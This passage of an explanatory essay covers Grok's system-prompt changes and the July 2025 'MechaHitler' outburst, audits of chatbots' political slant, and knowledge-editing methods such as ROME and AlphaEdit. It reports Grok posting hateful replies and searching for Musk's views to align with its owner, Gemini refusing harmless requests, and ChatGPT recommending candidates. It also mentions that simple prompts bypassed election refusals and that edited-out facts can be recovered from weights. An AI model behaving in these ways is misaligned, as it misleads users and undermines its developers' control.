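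xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok's replies around the clock. These measures make it harder to slip in a sentence and easier to notice the damage. They don't tell a reviewer which answers a proposed sentence will change.

### The lines xAI blamed in July 2025

In early July, xAI deliberately changed Grok's prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a new line telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another new line allowed "politically incorrect" claims as long as Grok could substantiate them. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without provocation.

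xAI did not blame the new lines. In the statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, the company said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of old instructions back into use. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Its engineers then ran ablations, which means that they removed parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour stopped, and identified these culprits:

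- a line telling Grok to "tell it like it is", even if that offended the politically correct
- a line telling it to pick up the tone, context and language of a post and answer in the same way
- a line telling it to write engaging replies "just like a human", without repeating information from the post

xAI connected only the line about tone to an effect of its own. It caused Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have responded responsibly or refused. The company blamed the lines collectively for the rest: Grok set aside its "core values" to make replies engaging, and it reinforced any leanings that users had already brought into the thread.

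None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and two of them aren't about politics. Matching the tone of a post is harmless when the post is about gardening, but not when a Nazi sympathiser wrote it, so the instruction's effect depends on text that strangers write later. A developer who tried the prompt on ordinary questions might have noticed only that Grok had become chattier. Instructions about tone change what kind of speaker the model imitates, and researchers have seen similarly broad changes of character after training on narrow material.

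Testing every combination of lines in advance isn't practical either, because each line can be present or absent. Three lines have 8 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion. xAI could narrow its search because it already knew which behaviour it was looking for.

xAI's account is the only one based on an experiment, but it gives no numbers, such as how often the offensive replies appeared with and without each line. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* instead ties the outburst to the instruction to be "politically incorrect". xAI withdrew both sets of instructions at the time, so the end of the outburst doesn't show which was responsible. xAI evidently didn't consider the "politically incorrect" instruction the main cause, because it restored a prompt containing it on 15 July.

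### Searches that no instruction requested

Users of xAI's next model, Grok 4, found a political influence that nobody had written into the prompt. When they asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, its reasoning log showed that it had searched for Musk's posts on the subject. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it ran similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. When the question about the conflict began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", Grok 4 gave a longer answer based on a range of sources.

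The published system prompt didn't mention Musk's opinions, and for contentious topics it called for sources representing all parties. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the searches, inferred that the model had combined the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI later gave much the same explanation in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It said that when the model was asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

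On 15 July xAI added a sentence to Grok's prompt requiring that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, the prompt had included a note that a fix to the underlying model was coming, which suggests that xAI regarded the instructions as a stopgap. Neither xAI nor The Decoder reports how many such searches Grok made before and after the change, so it is unclear how well the sentence worked.

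The case complicates the minimum-wage example. Suppose the developer's prompt tells the chatbot to consult a range of economists, but it finds and repeats the views of the company's owner. Reading the prompt wouldn't explain why, because the behaviour comes from the combination of the model's weights, the search tool and the wording of the question.

### Forty-one questions under successive prompts

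Screenshots of strange replies don't show how a prompt affects ordinary answers. The New York Times tried to measure this by asking Grok the same 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. The questions came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters used Grok's API, which lets programs query the model, and supplied the old prompts themselves. This is a much better design than comparing whatever users posted in May and July, because the questions stay the same.

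By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. FlowingData, a site about data and statistics, quotes the finding that answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder reports only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, without saying whether its answers had moved. *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, a report by the German news site heise online, supports FlowingData's account of a shift to the left and adds that the gap between subject areas had widened.

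About 14 of the 41 answers, or a third, moved left, too many to dismiss as a few odd replies. Someone who looked only at the average might have missed them and concluded that the prompts had pushed Grok's politics rightward. As far as anyone knows, xAI's instructions did not ask for more left-wing answers about abortion. The movement was uneven even within social issues. Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July.

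The answers also reversed quickly. According to heise online, an update immediately after the MechaHitler replies moved the answers markedly to the left, and within days they had moved back. The Decoder describes the update as a temporary rollback of the prompt. If so, the answers may have moved left because an earlier push to the right was removed, and not because the measures against hate speech had a new side effect.

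The reporters also put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", a business version that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the test's strongest evidence that the prompts caused the public version's slant, though it would be stronger if xAI had confirmed that both versions used identical weights. xAI was also replacing its model in July, and a new model can answer differently under the same prompt.

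The test has other limits. Counts of answers that moved left or right don't show how far they moved. Each new prompt changed several lines at once, so the results don't show which line moved which answer. The reporters supplied only the prompt, whereas Grok on X also reads the thread above a question, and xAI said the thread mattered greatly on 8 July. The reconstruction also depends on having the right historical prompts, and xAI's published record of them had gaps.

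### Grok's politics in 2026

xAI continued to present Grok as an alternative to left-leaning chatbots. In March 2026 its spokesperson described Grok 4.20 to Fox News as "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk shared examples in which it answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude ended up at yes. Selected screenshots from the owner are advertising, but they do show that Grok gave distinctive answers to particular questions.

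Independent tests had mixed results. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises the findings. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but 40% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and a smaller share contained only right-leaning ones. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in half.

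On trans rights, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone had intervened on certain topics. A targeted instruction would explain Grok's position, but so would training or another search for Musk's posts.

A study from October 2026 seems to contradict the Post's result. Convovo, a design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used the API to ask Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races. The question ended with the instruction "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's model recommended Democrats in 97%. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined the same question at first, although Parikh said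 that simple prompts could bypass the refusal.

The two tests used different versions of Grok, so its politics may have changed between June and October. The tasks also differed, and a model can argue for a left-leaning policy when asked about it but still recommend a Republican when told to name a candidate. The minimum-wage developer's chatbot might therefore give the new answer about employment but still recommend candidates as though that answer had not changed.

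Much of Grok's preference for Republicans seems to have come through web search. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers, and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. When Parikh switched off web access for a sample of 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 of them, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). A developer might change these recommendations more effectively by changing what the model searches for than by adding a sentence about parties to its instructions.

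### Rules that reach too far or stop too soon

An earlier failure at Google shows that the problem isn't limited to Grok or to system prompts. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people after some were inaccurate or offensive. The company had wanted a request for football players, for example, to produce people of various ethnicities. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as pictures of people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

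Raghavan speaks of tuning and doesn't mention a system prompt, so the case is only a comparison. But a written instruction could easily contain the same mistake. "Show a range of people" sounds reasonable for a picture of a football team but produces nonsense for a picture of a medieval king's court, because the rule leaves out the exceptions it needs.

A rule can also stop applying sooner than its authors may have wanted. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy found a possible example when they audited ChatGPT before and after the November 2026 US midterm elections. In the first audit, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension send questions through their own accounts. Political scientists on the project curated the questions, one of which gave the cost of living as the user's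 main concern and asked, "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?" ChatGPT nearly always set out the candidates' positions and left the choice to the user. It recommended someone outright in only 2 of 576 answers.

About a week after the election, Princeton CITP (2026) repeated the audit with 167 users. This time ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), and most of the candidates it suggested were Democrats. The increase is far too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain because the researchers also changed the questions to the past tense ("Who should I have voted for"). Asking past-tense questions about older races before the midterms would have helped to separate the effect of the wording from that of the date.

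Either explanation would fit a rule against advising people on how to vote in an upcoming election, because such a rule would no longer apply as written once the election was over or the question seemed to be about the past. ChatGPT's sources also changed. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into the product, but none did afterwards. The researchers can't show that the change in sources caused the recommendations, and outsiders can't see whether OpenAI enforces its election policy through the system prompt, training or the choice of sources.

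The audits also measured how a user's history affects the answers. ChatGPT's memory feature uses earlier conversations to tailor replies, so the model receives information that the developer didn't write. The researchers sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without being told whether memory was on. Because answers vary even within one setting, the researchers compared the difference between settings with the difference between two answers in the same setting.

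Before the election, turning memory on added 0.12 standard deviations to that difference, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. After the election, memory added 0.16 standard deviations to the difference, while the movement towards the user's party was 0.08 and no longer statistically clear (p = 0.07). These effects are small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. Memory also didn't explain the new recommendations, since 17 of the 34 came with memory off.

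Still, the effect of memory matters to a developer who tests an instruction in a fresh account. An instruction about the minimum wage might work there but have a slightly different effect for a user who has spent months discussing trade unions with the chatbot.

### What instructions do well

Despite these failures, instructions often change the answer the developer wanted to change. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when an X user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of his. WBUR doesn't say how xAI changed the answer, but the promised speed suggests that it edited the prompt. In the Times test, Grok gave an evasive answer under the prompt of 16 May when asked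 whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

Changing a model's instructions is quick and cheap. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a new system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts can also be more selective than simple steering, which helps if the model picks the right tokens. We can't tell from the Grok incidents how often models do so, because people take screenshots of a reply about baseball that turns to South Africa, but not of the many replies in which an instruction had no visible effect.

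People can also read an instruction, unlike a change to millions of weights. Users caught the February instruction because xAI had left the prompt visible to them. Readable prompts also let the company remove suspicious lines in July and let the Times reconstruct older versions of Grok. But outsiders can rely on a published prompt only if it is complete. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July outburst, the one about telling it like it is, was missing from its published prompt history. Begeek reports that researchers in the October 2026 study found additional instructions, hidden from users, in some requests to Grok.

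Finally, an instruction is easy to delete, but replies that the chatbot has already posted are harder to take back. After the July incident, users who asked Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler", because the model had no surname, searched the internet and found a viral meme about its predecessor. xAI responded by adding another instruction, not to trust outside sources about the model's own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. It later had to add the words "even when asked" to that instruction.

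## Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to make a correction last without an instruction in every conversation. Much of the research builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing. ROME's calculation is short enough to do by hand, and it shows how changing one fact can affect others.

### How ROME writes a fact

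A feed-forward block contains two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Meng and colleagues treat the later matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the list of activations that enters W, and the value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value carries some of the model's information about it.

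Suppose a developer wants the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. A program runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the name "Space Needle", and averages the activations that enter W to get k*, the subject's key. The program then searches for v*, an output of the block that makes the model continue "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris". During the search, a penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.

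Up to this point no weight has changed. What remains is to find a change Δ for which (W + Δ)k* = v* and which alters the values of other keys as little as possible. If the columns of K are keys from ordinary text, the edit changes their values by ΔK. Making the sum of the squares of ΔK as small as possible means solving

minimise tr(ΔCΔᵀ), subject to Δk* = v* − Wk*

where C = KKᵀ and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean) and records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. At the minimum, each row δ of Δ satisfies δC = μk*ᵀ for some number μ, so every row is a multiple of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The condition on k* then fixes the multiples:

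Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Λ is a column and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row. Their product is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

### How much of the shift leaks

Multiplying Δ by the key k of any other subject gives

Δk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The term in front of the fraction is the shift that changes the model's answer for the Space Needle's location to Paris. The fraction is a single number that gives the share of that shift the other subject receives.

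Suppose each key has only two numbers and C is the identity matrix, so ordinary text uses both directions equally. The Space Needle has the key k* = (1, 0), and another Seattle landmark, Pike Place Market, has the key k = (0.6, 0.8). Then k*ᵀk is 0.6 and k*ᵀk* is 1, so the edit also applies 60% of the Space Needle's shift to the market.

ROME leaks less onto keys that occur often in ordinary text. If C were ten in the direction of k and one at right angles to it, C⁻¹k* would be (0.676, −0.432), and the leak would fall to 0.06/0.676, or 9%. A subject that Wikipedia rarely mentions adds little to C, so ROME does little to reduce the leak onto that subject's key.

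A leak in one layer doesn't necessarily change an answer, because the other layers add their own contributions. Meng and colleagues measured how answers changed using CounterFact, a collection of false facts they wrote for the purpose. They inserted 7,500 of these facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After each edit, they also asked the model about neighbours, other subjects for which the old object was correct, as Seattle is for Pike Place Market.

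The edited model preferred the new object to the old one in 100% of direct tests and 96.4% of paraphrases. For the neighbours, it preferred the correct object in 75.4% of tests, down from 78.1% before the edits. In GPT-J, ROME lowered this share from 83.0% to 78.9%, while the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on the same kind of fact, lowered it to 10.3%.

### Other facts about the same subject

The formula predicts the largest leak for other facts about the Space Needle itself, but the neighbour test covers only other subjects. GPT models process text from left to right, so the key at "Needle" can't depend on the words that follow. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle has a height of" therefore produce the same key there, and both receive the whole shift. Whether the model still gives the right height depends on how much of the old information v* preserves and on what later layers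 do with it. Likewise, an edit with "the minimum wage" as its subject would shift the block's output for questions about the wage's current level, its history and the workers it covers.

To measure how editing one fact affects others, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models on invented facts about 200 entities and 50 relations, so that they could check everything a model had learned after an edit. The models kept their original answers for more than 99% of the facts that shared only a relation with the edited fact, but for between 17% and 57% of the facts that shared its subject. Models with more layers kept fewer of the answers about the same subject.

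Takahashi and colleagues also measured how much each edit shifted the block's output. In one of their 24-layer models, the output shifted on average 77% as much for facts that shared the edited fact's relation as for facts that shared its subject, yet almost all answers about the former stayed the same. The size of the shift in one layer is therefore a poor guide to how many answers will change. The training sentences had only three tokens each, so the percentages may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

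In ordinary models, the side effects can be worse for some groups of people than for others. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) built a set of 3,516 edits to biographical facts. One edit changes the mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. They then tested whether the model had become less confident that Barack Obama's mother tongue is English, and compared such changes in confidence by race, geographic origin and gender.

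They edited five models with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once. Mistral-7B-instruct did worst, with its confidence in the right answer falling in 33% of the cases by race and up to 37.5% by gender. Across the models, Black, East Asian and Jewish people were the most affected racial groups.

MEND uses a second network to propose weight changes. When it was used to edit a random person's citizenship, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black people in African countries and East Asian people in Asian countries. Citizens of North American countries were less affected. Halevy and colleagues suspect that the model entangles citizenship with race, and that its knowledge of North American subjects is more secure because it was trained on more text about them. Edits to birthplace, citizenship or gender were also particularly damaging to unrelated knowledge,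 such as a person's field of work. Lower confidence doesn't always change the answer, so these results are not error rates, but an ordinary locality score would not reveal the pattern.

### From one edit to thousands

Small side effects can add up over many edits. If each edit pushes an unrelated value by 1% of a full shift, 1,000 edits push it by about a third of a full shift when their directions are random (√1,000 × 1%), and by ten full shifts when they all point the same way.

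Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested for this kind of damage with eight tasks unrelated to the edited facts, including arithmetic, summarisation and judging a text's sentiment. Scores fluctuated and tended to fall over the first 20 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and the first 10 to LLaMA-1 7B. A single edit with KN, an older method that alters individual neurons, brought scores on every task close to zero.

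Gu and colleagues blame the size of the weight changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, a fifth of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, almost three quarters had. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the parts of an update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. When RECT kept 40% of each update, the edits retained more than 94% of their success and locality improved. The model also did better on most of the unrelated tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would still help after many more edits.

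A single ROME edit can ruin a model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) for such collapses and reports cases in which perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, exceeded one million. Most edits did far less damage. The unedited GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 17.8, and a ROME edit raised it to 44.5 on average, a figure that presumably leaves out the collapses. Perplexity rose less in two newer models, from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

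After 1,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL's perplexity was 17.9, so a thousand edits by one method can do less damage than one edit by another. ROME forces the edited key to produce exactly v*, whatever this does to other keys. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and allows small errors everywhere. For each layer it chooses Δ to minimise

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² over the new facts + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖² over the old keys

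where λ sets how much preserving old values counts against writing new ones. With a high λ, the layer gives up some accuracy on the new facts to protect the old.

### Confining the update

MEMIT only discourages leaks. *AlphaEdit* (2024) is designed to remove them for a chosen set of protected keys. In the two-number example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to Pike Place Market's key, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The developer can therefore use

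Δ = (v* − Wk*) × (0.8, −0.6) / 0.8

This edit gives the Space Needle the full shift and leaves the market untouched.

AlphaEdit does the same for many keys at once. It uses a sample of text to find the directions orthogonal to all the protected keys, called the null space. It then multiplies every update Δ by a projection P that removes all other directions. For any protected key k, Pk is zero, so ΔPk is zero whatever Δ contains.

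Protection has drawbacks even in the example. Only 0.8 of the length of k* lies along the permitted direction, so the update has to be 1.25 times as large. The update also affects unprotected keys. The original edit had no effect on a third key, (0, 1), but the confined edit shifts its output by −0.6/0.8, which is 75% of the full shift, in the opposite direction.

Every protected key that points in a new direction removes one dimension from the null space. In the example, protecting both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) leaves no dimensions, so the Space Needle's location can't be edited. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 dimensions, so many more of them can be protected. But if k* points in a random direction, protecting three quarters of the dimensions leaves only half of its length in the null space, so the update must be twice as large. Protecting 99% makes the update ten times as large. Earlier edits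 also need protection, so the null space shrinks with every correction the developer makes.

Real text also uses nearly every direction at least slightly, so an editor has to choose a threshold below which a direction counts as unused. A high threshold lets protected values change. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that, even then, the guarantee holds only if the null space is exact, whereas AlphaEdit estimates it from a limited sample.

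The protection can fail after thousands of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports a test that made 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to a Llama 3 model, 100 at a time. Early on, the edited matrix's most important directions stayed close to the original ones. By the end, the highest similarity between the edited and original directions was below 0.3, where 1 would mean no change, and the model's scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, had collapsed.

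*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) illustrates the decline with an exercise in which the model had to write a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, the model still wrote a correct program. After 4,000, it used "less than or equal to" where the task required "less than", and after 10,000 it produced almost nothing but blanks and stray characters. This is a single example, selected as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

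Other results are more favourable and suggest that the choice of protected text matters a great deal. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit stayed stable on OLMo2 and Llama 3 through 5,000 edits in sequence and 20,000 in a batch. On Qwen3, however, scores in mathematics and programming fell almost to zero with the usual covariance estimate from Wikipedia, but stayed near their original level with a covariance calculated by *Moir*'s method. The third key in the example suggests an explanation. Wikipedia contains few computer programs, so the directions needed for programming may look unused, and AlphaEdit would then put its updates there.

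Edits can also conflict with one another. The method in *BetaEdit* (2026) can make about 10,000 edits in Llama 3 when each is placed at the last token of the subject's name. In the same tests, when the edits were placed at the last token of the prompt instead, only 54.7% worked after 300 edits, and the model was effectively corrupted after 2,000. The prompt's last token is often a common word such as "is", so many edits had nearly the same key and interfered with one another. Several edits to the same subject cause a similar conflict, so a developer who wanted to change ten different answers about the minimum wage would have this problem immediately.

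Finally, edits in rarely used directions are easily lost in later fine-tuning. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning questions. After 100 edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points for MEMIT and 35 for AlphaEdit. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, fine-tuning lowered it from 93% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite these directions without penalty because the model's other answers don't depend on them. If so, the property that limits AlphaEdit's side effects also makes its edits fragile.

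### How tests flattered the edits

Some of these success rates also overstate what a user would see. Editing tests often use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens before predicting each new one. Suppose the new answer is a four-token name, and the edited model gets each token right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. Scoring each token separately gives 80%. But a user who asks for the name would see all of it correct only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), because nothing replaces the model's wrong tokens with correct ones.

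*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that some editing methods, though not all, did much worse when the model wrote freely and the test didn't cut off the text, according to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Hakimi and colleagues saw a similar gap when they looked for training text that OLMo-7B could reproduce. They found 6,831 candidate passages under teacher forcing, but only 634 passed when the model had to write them unaided. The later check also required a closer match, so teacher forcing doesn't explain the whole difference.

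Liu and colleagues also tested whether edited models handle negation, which the usual scores don't measure. They used each of nine methods to make 2,000 edits, such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. Then they asked the edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should avoid "English".

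After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new object for 95.6% of the ordinary sentences from CounterFact and 73.1% of the negated ones. Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse by editing in the statement that Darrieux's language is not English. When they then asked what her language is, the model answered 83.0% of the time with the object the edit had denied. They conclude that editing creates a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" that operates regardless of the rest of the sentence. Based on ROME's formula, this could happen because the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next.

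However, their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On WikiCounterfact, the methods gave the new object in answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions on Llama 3. Language models can also handle negation badly without any edit, so to isolate the effect of editing, we would need to know how often the original model completes the negated sentence with "French".

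Liu and colleagues used a true-or-false test, which avoids negation. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B to judge complete statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English". On CounterFact, the MEMIT-edited model had completed 93.4% of the original sentences with the new object, but it judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. If the right answer was always "true", as the test's design implies, the model rejected most of the facts it had apparently learned.

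### Whether the old fact survives

One possible reason for this inconsistency is that the old fact is still in the model. Holmov and colleagues looked for it by training a mask, which sets selected weights in an edited matrix to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 edits to make the model prefer the original answers again, then applied it to edits outside the training set.

The mask restored the original preference in 68% to 82% of the new cases with ROME, depending on the model, and in 70% to 78% with MEMIT. In most settings, the mask removed 10% or less of the weights in one edited matrix. A single pattern of zeros can hardly contain the original answers to more than a thousand new questions, so the model must still have had most of the information. This fits the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that several layers can contribute to recalling a fact, since ROME changes only one layer.

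Holmov and colleagues argue that editing works by drowning out the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35-fold, and attention in later layers gave this signal too much weight. The model gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing and the edited answers 0.87 afterward. When a mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the method depends on the masked weights.

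They did not test AlphaEdit, and their detailed analysis of attention covers only GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, so other methods and larger models could behave differently. But if a developer uses ROME or MEMIT to remove private or dangerous information from a model, someone with access to the edited weights may be able to recover it. The surviving information may also explain why related questions often get answers that fit the old fact.

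### Keeping edits outside the weights

A developer can leave the original weights unchanged by storing corrections separately and using them only when relevant. SERAC resembles the separate classifier in the minimum-wage example, but it compares each question with a list of stored edits. If one matches, a smaller model uses it to answer. GRACE stores key-value pairs at one layer. If a new input's activations are close enough to a stored key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the corresponding value. WISE keeps an edited copy of some weights beside the originals and chooses which to use for each input.

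In the two-number example, the market's key is 0.89 away from the Space Needle's key. If GRACE uses a radius of 0.7, it leaves the market's value unchanged, whereas ROME moved that value by 60% of the shift it applied to the Space Needle's.

But when GRACE wrongly matches a question to a stored key, the stored value completely replaces the right one. Suppose a rephrased question about the Space Needle produces a key at a distance of 1.0 from the stored one. With a radius of 0.7, GRACE misses it and the model answers "Seattle". If the developer widens the radius to 1.0, GRACE matches the rephrased question but also applies the whole edit to the question about the market. No radius works for both, because the unrelated question is closer to the stored key than the rephrased one. SERAC's classifier can make both mistakes too.

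Liu and colleagues leave these methods out of their tests. They don't consider retrieving corrections from an external store to be true editing, and they object that SERAC and WISE keep adding knowledge without discarding what is outdated, so the system has to grow. Storage is cheap, but every stored edit adds another chance of a false match. If each of 10,000 edits wrongly matched one question in a million, about 1% of all questions would receive a correction meant for something else.

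## What ought to follow when a fact is changed

An edit that changed only one sentence would leave the model giving contradictory answers. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2024, and a developer edits the model so that it names Donald Trump, not Joe Biden, as president of the United States. The edit is too narrow if the model still gives the president's party as Democratic, and too broad if the model also names a different capital.

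### One new president, eleven questions

The table works out what should happen to eleven answers when the only new information is that Trump is now president.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of the United States? | Joe Biden | Donald Trump | Change: this is the target |
| Who is the US commander-in-chief? | Joe Biden | Donald Trump | Change: the role belongs to the president |
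| Who is the president's spouse? | Jill Biden | Melania Trump | Change: follows from the new fact and one the model already has |
| Which party does the president belong to? | Democratic | Republican | Change: same reason |
| Is Joe Biden the president? | Yes | No | Change: there is one president at a time |
| Who is Joe Biden's wife? | Jill Biden | Jill Biden | Keep: doesn't depend on his office |
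| Who was president in 2022? | Joe Biden | Joe Biden | Keep: the edit concerns the present |
| Where does the president live? | The White House | The White House | Keep: the residence comes with the office |
| What is the capital? | Washington, D.C. | Washington, D.C. | Keep: unrelated |
| Who is the vice-president? | Kamala Harris | Not settled | Open: a change is likely, but the new fact doesn't name a successor |
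| Will import tariffs rise? | Uncertain | Not settled | Open: the probability should move, but by how much? |

The wording of a question doesn't reliably show whether its answer should change. The answer to the question about the commander-in-chief should change even though the question doesn't mention the president, while the White House question does mention the president and its answer should stay the same. "Jill Biden" is the old answer to two questions, but only one of those answers should change, so an editor can't simply suppress the name.

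Weight editing has trouble with both kinds of row. The question about the capital shares its subject, the United States, with the edit, so a method like ROME can change the answer to that question too. To answer the question about the spouse, the model has to work out who the president is and then recall whom that person married. Making "Trump" probable at the end of one sentence doesn't guarantee that the model will use it as an intermediate step in another.

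### Tests of consequences

In 2023, two benchmarks started to test rows like these. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built RippleEdits from edits to facts about well-known people and places. Its criteria, applied to the president, are:

- **Logical generalisation:** facts tied to the edited one by a rule should change with it, as the commander-in-chief does.
- **Composition:** chains that pass through the edited fact should change. A chain can continue from the new answer, as with the president's spouse, or lead up to the subject, as in "Who is president of the country where Seattle is?"
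- **Subject aliasing:** the new answer should also appear when the user writes "the USA".
- **Preservation:** if a relation has several correct answers, adding one shouldn't remove the others.
- **Relation specificity:** other facts about the subject, such as the capital, should stay.

MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, focused on composition, using questions that chain several facts together. Both groups found that edited models could usually repeat the new fact but often got its consequences wrong.

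Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, which tested five editing methods on RippleEdits with GPT-J. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but lost the right answer for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit had the highest loss, at 71.2%, perhaps because the text it protects doesn't cover the facts closest to a particular edit.

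These losses are much larger than the locality scores in the original ROME tests suggested, because RippleEdits also tests other facts about the same subject. Takahashi and colleagues found most of the damage in those facts too.

Huang and colleagues also found that facts that should have stayed the same were lost more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key, or when many of their keys were close together. For facts that should have changed, some closeness went with better results, but too much could go with worse ones. One matrix can't easily send two nearly identical keys to very different values, such as "Melania Trump" and "Republican". These are correlations across naturally occurring edits, so they don't prove that closeness causes the errors.

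Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, calculates targets for all the rows that should change before altering any weights. For each such row i, with key kᵢ, it chooses a new value vᵢ to minimise

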